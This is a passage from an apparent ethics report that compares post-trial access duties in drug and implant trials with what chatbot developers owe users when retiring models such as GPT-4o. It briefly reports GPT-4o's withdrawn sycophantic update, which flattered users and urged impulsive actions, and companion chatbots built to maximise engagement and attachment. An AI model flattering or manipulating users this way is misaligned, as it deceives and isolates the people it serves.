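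The worry about exploitation is greatest in poor countries. A company may test a drug where few people will ever be able to afford it, so local participants bear the risks while patients elsewhere benefit. Kurihara and colleagues argue that if the country can't make a successful drug part of its standard care, it is doubtful whether the trial should have taken place there. Some in the industry accept part of this argument. Kelman, Kang and Crawford (2019) set out the drug company Roche's approach in *Continued Access to Investigational Medicinal Products for Clinical Trial Participants*. They call it exploitative to take an effective trial treatment away from a patient who has no equivalent.

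Other arguments hold that the relationship between researcher and participant creates duties that continue after the trial ends. Kurihara and colleagues base these on the physician's general duty to put patients' health first. Millum discusses a more exact account by Henry Richardson and Leah Belsky, in which participants partly entrust their health to researchers by disclosing medical information, undergoing tests and giving up some control over their treatment. In return, researchers take on some responsibility for the conditions they are studying or are likely to find. They owe more to participants who are vulnerable or to whom they have reason to be grateful, and more when the relationship is long and intense. On this view, a researcher who saw someone every week for three years owes more than one who took a single blood sample.

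A trial can also leave people worse off than if they had never joined. For example, a limited course of HIV drugs may make the virus resistant and later treatment less effective. These participants have a claim to compensation for the harm the trial caused, but not for the illness they already had. Their consent to the risk may weaken that claim.

Millum's main point is that the reason for a duty determines who has it, and towards whom:

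| Reason | Who has the duty | Towards whom | How much they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from the trial | The researchers and sponsors who caused it | Participants whom the trial injured | Compensation in proportion to the harm |
| Relationship | The researchers, with the sponsor sharing the cost | Their own participants | More for vulnerable people and deeper relationships |
| Reciprocity | Researchers, sponsors and governments that took part in the research | Those who contributed to it | A fair return for the contribution |
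| Helping people in need, or correcting injustice | Anyone able to help | Everyone in equal need | No more to participants than to others |

Millum argues that people often give one reason for the duty and then mistakenly assign that duty to whoever has the money. If researchers harm someone, for instance, that alone doesn't oblige a foreign aid programme to repair the damage.

### Reasons against it

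Participants' need can't justify putting them before other patients, because someone outside the trial may be just as ill. Suppose a public clinic has drugs for 100 people and 150 need them. If it reserves 20 places for former participants, it may turn away 20 people who differ only in not having been in a trial. Millum would accept this if it meant treating more people overall, as when a trial leaves behind a clinic and trained staff that can keep serving the same community cheaply. Otherwise, sponsors who owe their participants treatment must add to the supply rather than divert it from others. A company that makes the drug can often do that, but it is harder for a public funder such as the US National Institutes of Health, which generally can't pay for treatment outside research.

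Uncertainty about the drug is a more practical obstacle. In a blinded trial, the investigators don't know who is taking the drug and who is taking the placebo, and Palacios notes that they may not find out until months after it ends. An investigator who continued whatever seemed to be working could prescribe a placebo. A participant may also respond well to a drug that turns out to be ineffective or unsafe for most people, or that the company stops making. Palacios concludes that decisions about one person should draw on everything known about the drug as well as on that person's response. This is a good reason to be cautious and to review the plan once results arrive, but a sponsor whose results are good can't use it to justify withholding the drug.

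Industry representatives have argued that supplying a drug after approval is the state's job. Jocelyn Ulrich of PhRMA, the US drug companies' trade association, took this position at a conference but agreed that sponsors should settle post-trial access before a trial starts (MRCT Center, 2014). Kurihara and colleagues agree that states must provide standard care but hold the sponsor responsible for its own participants until the drug becomes part of that care.

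Cho, Danis and Grady (2018) explain in *Post-trial responsibilities beyond post-trial access* that insured and uninsured participants are in the same position before a drug is approved, since neither can get it unless someone outside the ordinary health system provides it. After approval, transferring insured participants to that system may be enough, but uninsured participants may have no way to get the drug. A plan that ends on the approval date therefore appears to treat both groups alike but affects them very differently.

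A promise of continued supply may also persuade people to join a trial against their better judgement. Palacios gives the example of a free drug for life, which in some places might be an undue inducement. The concern is real for people who can't otherwise afford treatment, but they also have the most to lose if the supply stops. Keeping the trial's risks reasonable, which is already the ethics committee's job, seems to protect them better than withholding the drug afterwards. Sponsors may have their own motives for offering continued supply. Kurihara and colleagues warn that companies sometimes use post-trial access to justify "seeding trials", whose real purpose is to get physicians into the habit of prescribing a new product.

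Another objection is cost, which includes making the drug, monitoring side effects and keeping a supply chain open. Kurihara and colleagues reply that trials can be cheap compared with marketing, and that some sponsors have willingly changed their protocols when medical ethics required it. The strength of the objection depends on the drug, the number of participants and, above all, how long the duty lasts.

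### What companies and countries do

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) adapts the Declaration's principles for places with few resources. Its Guideline 6, which Kelman and colleagues quote, requires researchers and sponsors to at least plan for continued access to treatments that "have demonstrated significant benefit". The word "significant" may exclude a treatment that paragraph 34 of the Declaration would cover, and planning for access is easier than supplying the treatment.

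Roche has had a public policy on this since 2013. It supplies a trial drug free of charge after the trial if the patient has a life-threatening or severe condition and needs the drug to stay well, has no appropriate alternative, and complies with any legal requirements. It won't do so if:

- the drug is on sale in the patient's country and reasonably accessible, for instance through insurance;
- Roche has stopped developing the drug, or the data suggest that it doesn't work for the condition;
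- Roche has reasonable concerns about its safety; or
- local law forbids the supply.

Most of these exceptions concern the patient's interests or the law, but a company can stop developing a drug for purely commercial reasons. The policy would then release Roche from its commitment even to someone who was doing well and had no other treatment. Paragraph 34 has no such exception, so a sponsor that wanted one would need an ethics committee's approval.

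Roche's trials of etrolizumab, a drug for the bowel disease ulcerative colitis, show how a company can provide continued access in stages. Roche planned to enrol up to 2,600 people in 44 countries. Afterwards, participants could enter a follow-on study in which everyone received the drug, for up to seven years from the first enrolment. Those who still needed it after that could seek it under the policy's criteria, subject to the trial results. A company can probably justify such a study more easily than supply alone, because the study also produces data.

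Brazil went much further. For more than a decade, sponsors there had to supply effective trial drugs free and indefinitely, according to *Latin America Roundup*, a bulletin from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Resolutions by health and ethics bodies imposed this duty until a statute replaced them in May 2024, according to Machado Meyer's *Decree regulating Human Research Law is finally published* (2025). The new law lets a sponsor stop once the public health system offers the drug. Congress also voted to let sponsors stop five years after the drug goes on sale in Brazil. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva vetoed that limit, but Congress overturned the veto in June 2025, and the limit became law on 2 July, according to Souto Correa's *Legislative Update* (2025).

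The five-year limit on free treatment runs from when the drug reaches the market, not from when the trial ends. If the drug takes three years to get there, a participant could have eight years of free treatment. After that, participants who can't afford the drug could lose access to it if the public system still doesn't offer it. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, had asked for the veto, and its medicines campaign, MSF Access, called the reversal "a serious setback". Industry feared losing trials. Souto Correa's *Brazilian National Congress Overturns Presidential Veto of the New Legal Framework* cites a study by the drug companies' association Interfarma and the consultancy IQVIA, which estimated that indefinite supply would drive away about 2 billion reais of investment. The companies had an obvious interest in a high figure, but fewer trials would mean fewer Brazilians getting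 new drugs early, so current and future participants may want different rules.

Sponsors don't always make such commitments. *Globalization in clinical drug development for sickle cell disease* (2024) lists trials of sickle cell drugs, and only one of their protocols set out clear measures for supplying the drug afterwards. Participants may still get the treatment without a plan, or lose it despite one. According to the same review, even good plans reach very few people with the disease, because most never join a trial.

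### Duties that fall between several parties

The 2013 wording of the Declaration gave sponsors, researchers and governments a joint duty without dividing it among them, so each could reasonably expect one of the others to act. Jacobs, Murphy-Beiner and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *When the Trial Ends* that people are less likely to carry out a responsibility when it is vague.

A sponsor and a research site can sign a contract and still disagree about who is responsible for participants after the trial. Clinical Leader (2025), a trade publication, describes a site that expected the sponsor to keep supplying the drug, while the sponsor expected the site or the patient's own physician to move people to standard care. Contracts between sponsors and sites often detail payment and publication rights but don't mention post-trial access. *Perspectives of stakeholders on post-trial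 access arrangements in Ethiopia* (2025) reports that sponsors and researchers in Africa often discontinue successful treatments when trials end, and that many countries there lack the regulators to stop them.

Paragraph 34 of the Declaration of Helsinki now makes sponsors and researchers responsible for post-trial arrangements, which should help. But it doesn't divide that responsibility between them or settle who pays if a government that agreed to take over withdraws. A useful plan would name the organisation that will supply the drug, the date another will take over, and the organisation that will supply it if the handover fails.

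### Psychedelic trials and the end of a relationship

Jacobs and colleagues focus mainly on trials of psychedelics, hallucinogenic drugs such as psilocybin that researchers are testing against depression and other conditions. A participant typically takes a high dose one to three times, with one or two therapists present for up to eight hours. The therapists also meet with the participant beforehand to build trust and afterward to help them make sense of the experience. When the trial ends, the participant may lose the therapists as well as the drug.

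One of the paper's co-authors, Ian Rouiller, was among 20 people in a 2015 pilot study at Imperial College London. After two doses of psilocybin, his lifelong depression lifted for about three months and then gradually returned. He emailed the team, increasingly desperate to know when he could have the treatment again. They were kind but couldn't offer it. He went back to antidepressants that did little for him, and it took him four years to get into another trial. He writes that finding something that worked had made life "almost more difficult" afterwards. By six months, a third of the participants who had responded to the treatment had relapsed.

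Jacobs and colleagues argue that losing access to the drug harms a participant even if their depression score only returns to where it started, because the person now knows that relief exists and can't have it. They concede that not everyone will share this intuition, and they point to other harms that don't depend on it. Some participants look for the drug elsewhere, as at least three of the 20 in the pilot did, and risk prosecution, adulterated drugs or incompetent therapists. When the scheduled support ends, others are still struggling with painful material that the sessions brought up.

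Jacobs and colleagues also apply Richardson and Belsky's account, in which researchers owe participants more when their relationship is deeper. Therapists in psychedelic trials try to build closeness because the treatment may depend on it, and participants are unusually vulnerable while under the drug. Because the trial depends on participants' trust, Jacobs and colleagues argue that everyone involved in running it, including the sponsor, shares responsibility for what happens to them when it ends.

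Jacobs and colleagues therefore propose post-trial care, which is broader than post-trial access. It could include peer groups, counselling, information about mental health and the risks of psychedelics, and, for some people, further sessions with the drug. After a later trial at Imperial, an assistant psychologist offered mindfulness-based counselling, and many participants took it up. Some research centres run low-cost support groups, but sponsors don't yet fund them, and therapists sometimes work in them unpaid.

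Further doses are the most contentious part of the proposal, since nobody has established how many are best or how safe repeated treatment is. Jacobs and colleagues reply that approving a drug for everyone takes far more evidence than deciding what to try next for one patient. Some people in the pilot had already tried as many as eleven treatments without success, so a good response to psilocybin was worth taking seriously. That is reasonable, but a single recovery is weaker evidence in depression than in an illness that rarely improves without treatment, because depression can ease by itself and the pilot had no placebo group to show how often it would have.

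Critics may also object that aftercare is health care, which research funders have no mandate to pay for. Jacobs and colleagues answer that ordinary health services don't yet offer this kind of support, and that studying it during trials would help create it. To keep aftercare from distorting the results, researchers can fix their main measurements in advance and report any extra help participants receive.

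The case for aftercare rests on ethical argument, a few studies and one detailed personal account. High take-up of counselling shows that participants wanted it, but not that it prevented relapses. Counselling is still easier to defend than further doses, because it requires no unlicensed drug and a sponsor can offer it even when the drug has failed.

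## Whether the duties of trial sponsors apply to chatbot developers

Trial sponsors owe something to participants because participants take risks that mostly benefit other people, trust researchers with their health, and often can't get the drug anywhere else. A chatbot developer owes its users something similar only where similar facts hold. Some of them hold for a minority of users, but they don't for most. Someone who used GPT-4o to tidy up emails, for example, has no claim to lifelong access to it.

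### How a user differs from a participant

Chatbot users are customers who sign up to get something for themselves, whereas a trial exists to produce knowledge. The developer was also never their physician, so duties that come from the medical profession don't apply to it.

No trial has shown that GPT-4o does anyone good. The case for it rests mainly on what its users say about it.

Chatbot users also have substitutes, whereas trial participants often have no other treatment. Even someone attached to GPT-4o can try several other models the same evening.

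Having millions of users probably doesn't make a chatbot developer's position decisively different from a trial sponsor's. Kelman and colleagues report that Roche had about 1.5 million people enrolled in its ongoing trials in April 2017, and it still had a policy on continued access. A drug company also has to make every dose, whereas one running copy of a model can serve many people. Judging each person's need is harder to do at scale. Under Roche's policy, the patient's own physician helps to decide whether the patient could otherwise get the drug. Nobody does this for a chatbot user, so a developer needs rules that work without individual assessment.

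The most awkward difference between trial drugs and chatbots is that attachment to a chatbot may itself be harmful. Someone with HIV doesn't get sicker by relying on antiretroviral drugs, but someone who can't get through an evening without GPT-4o may have given up friends or sleep for it. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) define harm by comparison with two hypothetical worlds, one without the companion and one in which its makers designed it more responsibly. By that definition, a relationship with a chatbot can harm a person by isolating them, and ending it suddenly can harm them again. Keeping the model available would spare them the sudden ending but prolong their isolation.

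### Reciprocity: what users gave the developer

The claim to a fair return is strongest when people have given a lot. Van Stuijvenberg, Bassil and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies*, explain why scholars think this claim is especially strong in trials of devices implanted in the brain or nerves. Participants undergo surgery, usually as a last resort, and face more uncertainty than in most trials. They may also have to train with the device for months before it helps them.

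GPT-4o's users did not undergo surgery, and they had plenty of alternatives. Some did put in a lot of effort, and Lai describes people learning the model's quirks and building their working methods around its output. But they did this for their own purposes, not as a favour to the developer, just as a carpenter who spends years getting used to a particular plane isn't doing the manufacturer a favour.

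Users did give OpenAI information. The company may use their conversations on personal plans to train later models unless they opt out. By OpenAI's account, feedback on GPT-4o also shaped its successors, so the people who protested in August 2025 helped to build the products that replaced it. But each person contributed very little and got a service in return, often for free. If joining a drug trial doesn't entitle someone to lifelong treatment, as Millum argues, then sending a few thousand chat messages certainly doesn't entitle a user to keep GPT-4o for life.

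Some users also bore a risk. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them instead of telling the truth. Knox and colleagues quote the company's admission that the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI learned from exposing its users to this risk, without the consent process or monitoring that a trial would have had. Anyone the update hurt has a good claim to honesty about what happened, to help and perhaps to compensation, but continued access to GPT-4o seems a poor remedy.

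Users on personal plans therefore have a weak claim based on reciprocity, perhaps to a say in what the successor is like. Business customers have almost no such claim, because OpenAI doesn't train on their data by default and they paid for the service they received.

### Exploitation: whether users could refuse

Trials may exploit people who agree to poor terms because they have no other way to get treatment. An adult choosing a chatbot is in a much better position because competing products are easy to find, several are free, and going without a chatbot is an option.

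But a person who could easily have refused at the start may find it hard to refuse later. When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025, it did so only for subscribers, so attached users on the free plan had to pay to undo the loss. The company had innocent reasons for this, since old models cost money to run and it needed to limit demand. Still, when a company causes a loss and then charges people for relief from it, it has more power over them than most sellers have over their customers.

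That power can be much greater with medical implants. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) cites a trial that ran short of money and had to remove its participants' devices. Some participants were willing to take out second mortgages to keep them. An ordinary ChatGPT subscription costs far less, but a developer that raised the price of an old model for users who couldn't give it up would be doing something similar on a smaller scale.

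Some users were already vulnerable when they started using the chatbot, including children, people in a mental health crisis who couldn't get care, and people with nobody else to talk to. The argument from exploitation holds for them, but it is mainly an objection to the terms on which the company accepted them as users, not to retiring the model. Keeping the model available might prolong a lonely teenager's attachment, but it would hardly remedy the company's having made money from it.

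### Argus II and the NeuroVista trial

Medical implants are a closer comparison to chatbots than drugs are, because the patient already has the device and depends on a company to keep it working.

The American company Second Sight made the Argus II, a retinal implant for people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, a genetic disease that destroys the eye's light-sensitive cells. Its 60 electrodes gave them crude black-and-white vision. *Brain-computer interface commercialization* (Powell and Zhou, 2026) describes one patient who could make out a singer on a stage and the stripes of a crosswalk. European regulators approved the device in 2011. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2013, under an exemption for rare diseases that required proof of safety but only a probable benefit.

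Second Sight had hoped to reach 2,000 patients within five years. It reached about 350 in nearly a decade and earned roughly $32 million, after taking in almost $300 million in investment and grants. It began phasing out the Argus II in 2019. In March 2020 it announced that it was laying off 80 of its 108 employees, and it stopped offering upgrades. Healthcare Packaging's *Second Sight Leaves Patients with Obsolete Implants* points out that the company's website still promised "the capacity for future hardware and software upgrades". Users could either keep an implant that nobody would repair or have surgery to remove it.

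One patient, Ross Doerr, said the company didn't contact any of its patients after its financial trouble in 2020, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Bionic eyes*. Many learned of the company's situation from an investigation by the magazine IEEE Spectrum, which Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'* summarises. The magazine also reported that Barbara Campbell was changing trains in the New York subway when her implant beeped and shut down, and she lost the patches of light and dark she had seen with it for four years (Science Friday reprints the passage). Once support had ended, a failure like that was likely to be permanent.

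The other case comes from a trial by NeuroVista, another American company, of a brain implant that warned people with epilepsy of coming seizures. Rita Leggett, an Australian participant, had lived with severe epilepsy since she was three and couldn't go to the supermarket alone, according to the Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*. The warnings let her take medication in time. She told the New Yorker that she and the device "were calibrated together" and "became one," in a passage that downes.ca's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* reproduces.

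*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) draws on interviews over six years with one participant in a trial of NeuroVista's implant. With the implant, she gained a new sense of control over her life. NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, about three years after her operation. The people running the trial let her keep the implant for as long as they could, but without the company nobody could replace a battery or repair a broken lead, and surgeons took it out. She suffered lasting trauma at losing her sense of control. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook call this the first reported case of its kind and possible evidence that the removal infringed a patient's rights.

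Others in the trial felt differently from that person. *Embodiment and Estrangement*, which reports interviews with several participants, quotes one as saying "with this device I found myself" and places another at the opposite end of the range of responses.

### What ethicists concluded about implants

In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, Anders Sandberg, a philosopher then at Oxford, responded to the Argus II story by asking what a company owes people when its devices become part of them. Among those who have tried to answer, Powell and Zhou draw mainly commercial lessons, such as starting with a simpler product and choosing a condition with enough patients. Following these lessons would make failures rarer, but they don't cover what a failing company should do for the patients it already has.

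The bioethicist Joseph Fins goes furthest, proposing a principle of non-abandonment under which investigators and sponsors who implant a device in a trial have "a clinical responsibility to provide on-going care" and must pay for it. *The ethics of explantation* (Hansson, 2021) would extend the principle to implants outside the brain. It describes a trial of deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes deliver current to the brain, for severe depression. Participants who had improved could keep the implant only if they paid for its upkeep or found a donor, because the project covered only its removal or a rechargeable battery. Even that was more than most sponsors offered. Sponsors of such trials plan from the outset to take away something that works, which Hansson finds hard to reconcile with the international guidelines on continued access.

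van Stuijvenberg and colleagues turn ideas like these into advice for ethics committees, and they grade it. "Must" marks a legal requirement, "should" comes from ethical guidelines, and "it is recommended" rests on academic argument. Participants must have a choice about removal, so nobody may force surgery on them. Continued access for everyone who benefits is only recommended, as is a plan for the manufacturer's bankruptcy. The strongest protection is therefore against an unwanted operation, and a chatbot's retirement involves nothing like that. What chatbot users want is continued supply, and even for people with electrodes in their brains the authority for that is thinner.

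Implants also differ from chatbots in what people lose. Participants who lose a working device may relapse into severe illness or lose an ability such as speech or movement, which *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* calls "deprivation harms". Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, add that a person can come to experience an implant as part of their own body. They quote a robotic arm user who went from saying that she moved the arm to saying "I moved my arm". Losing a device that remains a mere tool matters about as much as having to replace a broken keyboard.

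Most users rely on a chatbot as they would on a keyboard, as a tool they can replace, though rebuilding a working routine takes longer than plugging in a new keyboard. Emotional attachment isn't quite like relying on a tool or on a part of oneself. People who grieved for GPT-4o mostly described losing a friend or partner, not a part of themselves. The arguments about bodily integrity therefore don't apply to their loss, though it can still be serious.

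A chatbot developer compares badly with the implant companies. Second Sight and NeuroVista had run out of money, whereas OpenAI retired GPT-4o while running many other models. Bringing back a model also doesn't require surgery, as reimplanting a device does.

### Non-abandonment: whether the developer invited reliance

Fins's principle starts from the sponsor's act of implanting a device in a person. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot developer is designing the chatbot so that people come to rely on it.

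Knox and colleagues report that the makers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot popular in China, optimised it for engagement and designed it to be "always reliable, sympathetic, affectionate". A company that sells a chatbot as a friend should expect customers to treat it as one. Yet Knox and colleagues observe that such companies face few expectations to plan for the end of the product. They suggest insurance to keep the servers running, or a contractual duty to release the code.

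What a developer owes dependent users depends partly on whether it intended them to feel close to the chatbot. Jacobs and colleagues argue that therapists in psychedelic trials owe participants more because the therapists cultivate closeness partly as a means to an end. The same reasoning applies to a company that makes a chatbot warm because warm chatbots keep subscribers, though it has less force if the closeness was a side effect.

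GPT-4o is a harder case than XiaoIce. OpenAI offered it as a general assistant, and most people used it as one. Knox and colleagues argue that optimising for engagement makes sycophancy worse and cite OpenAI's account of the update it withdrew, but this doesn't show that the company set out to make people attached. By August 2025 its intentions mattered less, because thousands of people had told it what they stood to lose. Anyone at OpenAI planning another removal then knew that some users would be upset.

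The argument therefore holds for attached users of companion apps from the day they sign up, and for attached users of GPT-4o from August 2025 at the latest. It is weaker for people who relied on GPT-4o for work. OpenAI invited programmers to build on dated versions but published notice periods alongside them, so it invited reliance only for a limited time. People who built a custom GPT in the app had no such schedule, so they have a somewhat better claim.

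Developers can retire a chatbot without abandoning its users. Therapists also end treatment, but are expected to prepare the patient first. The duty not to abandon users seems to require developers to warn them in advance and help those who take the loss hardest.

### The Helsinki conditions applied to two models

Paragraph 34 of the Declaration of Helsinki can also serve as a checklist. Claude Opus 3, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, is a useful comparison to GPT-4o. Anthropic released it in March 2024, two months before GPT-4o, and it too had devoted users. Anthropic retired it in January 2026, a month before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but kept it available to paying subscribers.

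| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned in advance | No plan at launch. OpenAI reversed its first removal within days. | No plan at launch. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its public models. |
| Continuing need | Likely for some users, who described broken working routines and grief. The number is unknown. | Plausible for some users. The number is unknown. |
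| Shown benefit | No trial, only users' reports | No trial, only users' reports |
| Reasonable safety | Disputed. OpenAI withdrew one update as too sycophantic and faces lawsuits over harm to users. | No comparable lawsuits, but no study of long-term use either |
| Independent approval of exceptions | None | None |
| Disclosure at the start | General terms allowing the company to change its service | General terms allowing the company to change its service |

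Read literally, the clause requires nothing of either company, because it covers only treatments that a trial has found beneficial. A drug company has to run trials before it can sell a drug, so it can't avoid the duty by not looking for a benefit. But a chatbot developer can sell a model to millions of people without finding out whether it does them good. It would be strange to stop at the literal reading, because developers could then owe their users less by studying them less.

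A developer could instead use weaker evidence, such as a survey that follows users before and after a retirement. But that would mostly measure how much users need the model, and people can need something that doesn't benefit them. Smokers feel worse without cigarettes, but that doesn't show that cigarettes were good for them. Many of GPT-4o's users may have benefited from it, and some probably became more isolated. The benefit and safety conditions would require OpenAI to try to distinguish these groups before promising either of them more.

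Even if a model failed both conditions, its users would still be owed some help. Kelman and colleagues write that when a trial drug proves ineffective or unsafe, the company normally stops supplying it, but the investigator and the local health system still have to move participants to appropriate care. For someone who depends on a harmful chatbot, help with stopping is the closer equivalent of post-trial care.

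The two companies score about the same on planning at launch, disclosure and independent approval. But subscribers attached to Opus 3 could keep talking to it, while those attached to GPT-4o lost it after fifteen days' notice. The difference came from a choice that Anthropic made late and could presumably reverse. Paragraph 34 requires advance planning so that participants don't have to depend on a sponsor's goodwill when the trial ends.

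Independent approval is the condition least like anything in the chatbot industry. Dutch ethics committees' reviews of neural implant trials give some idea of what it would involve. *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants* (Bassil and Jongsma, 2025) reports that the committees barely discussed what would happen after trials of stimulators that were already standard care, because participants could keep getting those through ordinary medicine. The question always came up in the two trials of brain-computer interfaces, which read brain signals to control a machine. One committee asked for free continued access for participants who wanted it, and for confirmation that the materials could safely stay in the body.

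An outside panel for chatbots could likewise review a coding model with an obvious successor quickly and spend more time on a model that many people use for company. Two trials are far too few to show that such review improves what participants get, but in these two, someone other than the sponsor asked before the trial began what would happen when it ended.

### Promises, created dependence and consumer fairness

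A duty to users can come from sources other than research ethics, most simply from a promise. Second Sight told patients to expect upgrades, and some of them presumably agreed to eye surgery partly for that reason. Breaking that promise would have been wrong even without a theory of post-trial duties.

Chatbot companies make promises too, often casually. After restoring GPT-4o in August 2025, Altman said publicly that users would get plenty of notice if OpenAI ever withdrew it. In January 2026 OpenAI gave them fifteen days, which is hard to call plenty. People reasonably plan around what a chief executive tells them, even though such a remark is not a contract. A duty based on that promise covers anyone who relied on it, whether for work or companionship, but extends only to what the company said. A developer can avoid the duty by promising nothing, which is a weakness if the people most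 in need of protection never read announcements.

Someone who makes another person dependent on them can owe that person more than a contract specifies. A mountain guide is free to turn a client away, but after leading a client to a ridge they couldn't have reached alone, the guide can't leave them there, even if the contract doesn't mention the descent. The guide has this duty because they put the client in a position where being left would hurt them, and it ends when the client is safely down.

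How much a developer owes on this ground depends on how far it caused the dependence, whether it could have foreseen it, and how much it gained from it. The developer of a companion app that asks users not to leave scores high on all three. A developer scores low if someone adopted its model as a confidant contrary to its design. Users are also partly responsible, since they chose to keep talking to a model such as GPT-4o. But many of them couldn't have known at the start how attached they would become, and the company could better predict this because it had millions of other users to learn from.

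This ground explains more of the GPT-4o case than any of the arguments borrowed from trials, and it applies even though subscribers were not research participants. It also holds if the attachment itself is harmful, because a guide who has led a client somewhere dangerous has more reason to help them down and should not keep them there.

Ordinary consumer fairness covers a different set of people. Lai quotes a user who wrote, "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel." If a company advertises a menu of models and uses it to sell a year's subscription, removing the one a customer chose looks like changing the goods after the sale. The natural remedy is a refund for the unused months or the chance to cancel without penalty. Lai also quotes a user who called choosing whom to talk to "a basic right", but that is a much larger claim, since shops often drop products without violating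 anyone's rights.

This kind of fairness protects the translator and the grieving subscriber equally, since it doesn't depend on why they wanted GPT-4o. But it gives little to people on the free plan. A refund may be all that someone who lost a tool needs, but it doesn't really address the loss of a confidant.

### The view that fair notice is enough

Many people will think all this is far too elaborate. On their view, a developer sells a service to adults, says in its terms that the service may change, and owes them honest notice before it does. People grow fond of cafés, hairdressers and television series, and sometimes take it very hard when they lose them. But we don't usually conclude that a café's owner must keep it open for the regulars, even if one of them has nobody else to talk to.

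Respect for adults is part of this view's appeal. A company that owes special care to dependent users has to find out who they are, which means studying people's private conversations and deciding which customers can't cope. Many users would find that more insulting than losing the model. A simple rule also makes obligations clear to everyone, including small developers that could never afford to run an old model for years.

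A stronger duty would also burden other people. Chips that serve an old model's last users can't serve anyone else. Developers might respond by making their models colder, or by turning away lonely people in case they become a liability. Some of those people would have been better off with a warm chatbot for two years than with none.

The view that sponsors have limited duties after a trial has some support within research ethics. In *Canadian research ethics board members' attitudes toward benefits from clinical trials*, one board member said that researchers are "not out there to continue to treat", and others mentioned cost and the importance of honouring consent forms. In *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants*, a developer of visual implants called it a "grey area" whether companies deserve blame for not providing access after early trials, because participants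 hear many times that they may not benefit and still agree to take part. If that position is defensible for people who have had surgery, it should be stronger for people who subscribed to a chatbot.

Jacobs and colleagues consider a purely transactional view of trials, in which researchers owe only what the protocol requires and the repair of any harm they cause. A researcher who noticed signs of an unrelated illness would then be free to say nothing. Few people accept that, so few really believe that the agreement sets the limit of what researchers owe. The same is probably true of chatbots. If a company could see that retiring a model was driving some users to talk of suicide, hardly anyone would think that the notice it had sent the month before was all it owed them.

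The other reply concerns what people agreed to. Zhao and Lin distinguish between whether a participant validly agreed at the start to an implant's later removal and whether that agreement still has authority after the device has become part of their life. A valid agreement can lose its authority because nobody can know beforehand what living with the device will be like. They compare the original consent to an advance directive, a statement of a person's wishes about future medical care. Doctors generally don't hold a competent patient to one after the patient has changed their mind.

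Zhao and Lin's argument applies only in part to chatbots. Accepting ChatGPT's terms in 2024 doesn't show that a user foresaw, or accepted, what losing GPT-4o would feel like in 2026. But an advance directive concerns what others may do to a person's body, and a change of mind works as a veto, whereas a customer's change of mind doesn't oblige a company to keep supplying a product. Zhao and Lin also limit their argument to devices that connect directly to the brain and that people experience as part of their own agency. They propose asking participants for consent again at intervals, and a developer could easily adapt that idea by periodically reminding users that their model will eventually be retired.

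Developers therefore seem to owe most users, including nearly everyone who uses a model only for work, little more than fair notice. That notice has to reach users, give a date that the developer keeps to, and leave enough time to act on it. Two weeks may be plenty of time to change a model's name in a piece of software but far too little to rebuild a year's worth of custom instructions.

Notice is not enough if the company has promised more, or if it has encouraged an attachment and profited from it. The argument about adults also does not cover children. A thirteen-year-old who has talked to the same companion chatbot every night for a year never meaningfully agreed to its terms, and may not know what to do with a month's notice.

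## What to promise at launch and how much notice to give

If developers owe most users little more than fair notice, it matters what counts as fair. A developer can tell people at launch, before anyone depends on a model, how long it will last, and can warn them again shortly before retiring it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft publish minimum notice periods, but only for customers who call a model through an API. Chat app users have had to rely on looser statements.

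### Three companies' policies for API customers

OpenAI's minimum notice period depends on the type of model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, and at least three months for specialised variants, such as versions tuned for chat or programming. It may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, and it advises customers not to build important products on them unless they can switch quickly. All of these minimums apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline".

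That exception has no minimum notice period. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page still promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" when the company had to retire a model early. By November, OpenAI had removed that sentence. It may only have been tidying the page. It still promises to notify affected customers, but no longer commits to giving them as much notice as it reasonably can.

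Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for all publicly released models. Anthropic also gives each active model an earliest retirement date, such as "not sooner than June 9, 2027". These dates appear to fall a year after release. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, came out on 24 November 2025 with an earliest retirement date of 24 November 2026. Anthropic will retire it on 22 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026). Anthropic labels the dates tentative, but a customer who checked at launch would have had a fair idea of how long the model would last.

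Microsoft, which sells access to models from OpenAI and others through its Foundry service, goes furthest. When a model becomes generally available, Microsoft normally schedules its retirement for 18 months later. After 12 months, new customers can't start using it. Existing customers get a reminder at least 60 days before retirement and can usually test the replacement for about 90 days. Microsoft doesn't name the replacement until 90 to 120 days before retirement, because a better one may come out first. It grants no extensions, and it reserves the right to retire a model early over a security or compliance problem.

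These differences come more from business decisions than from technical limits. OpenAI will stop running customers' fine-tuned versions of the August 2024 GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. As of May 2026, Microsoft was scheduled to keep running fine-tuned versions of the same model until October 2027.

### What OpenAI told people who use ChatGPT

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, with "no deprecation period at all", as Willison noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025). The next day Sam Altman wrote that the model would return for subscribers and that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post in which he also called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people "depended on in their workflows". On 12 August he promised that "If we ever do deprecate it,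 we will give plenty of notice", which users later held against him.

At a dinner with reporters that week, Altman said "we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout", according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. He added that only a very small percentage of users had intense relationships with a model.

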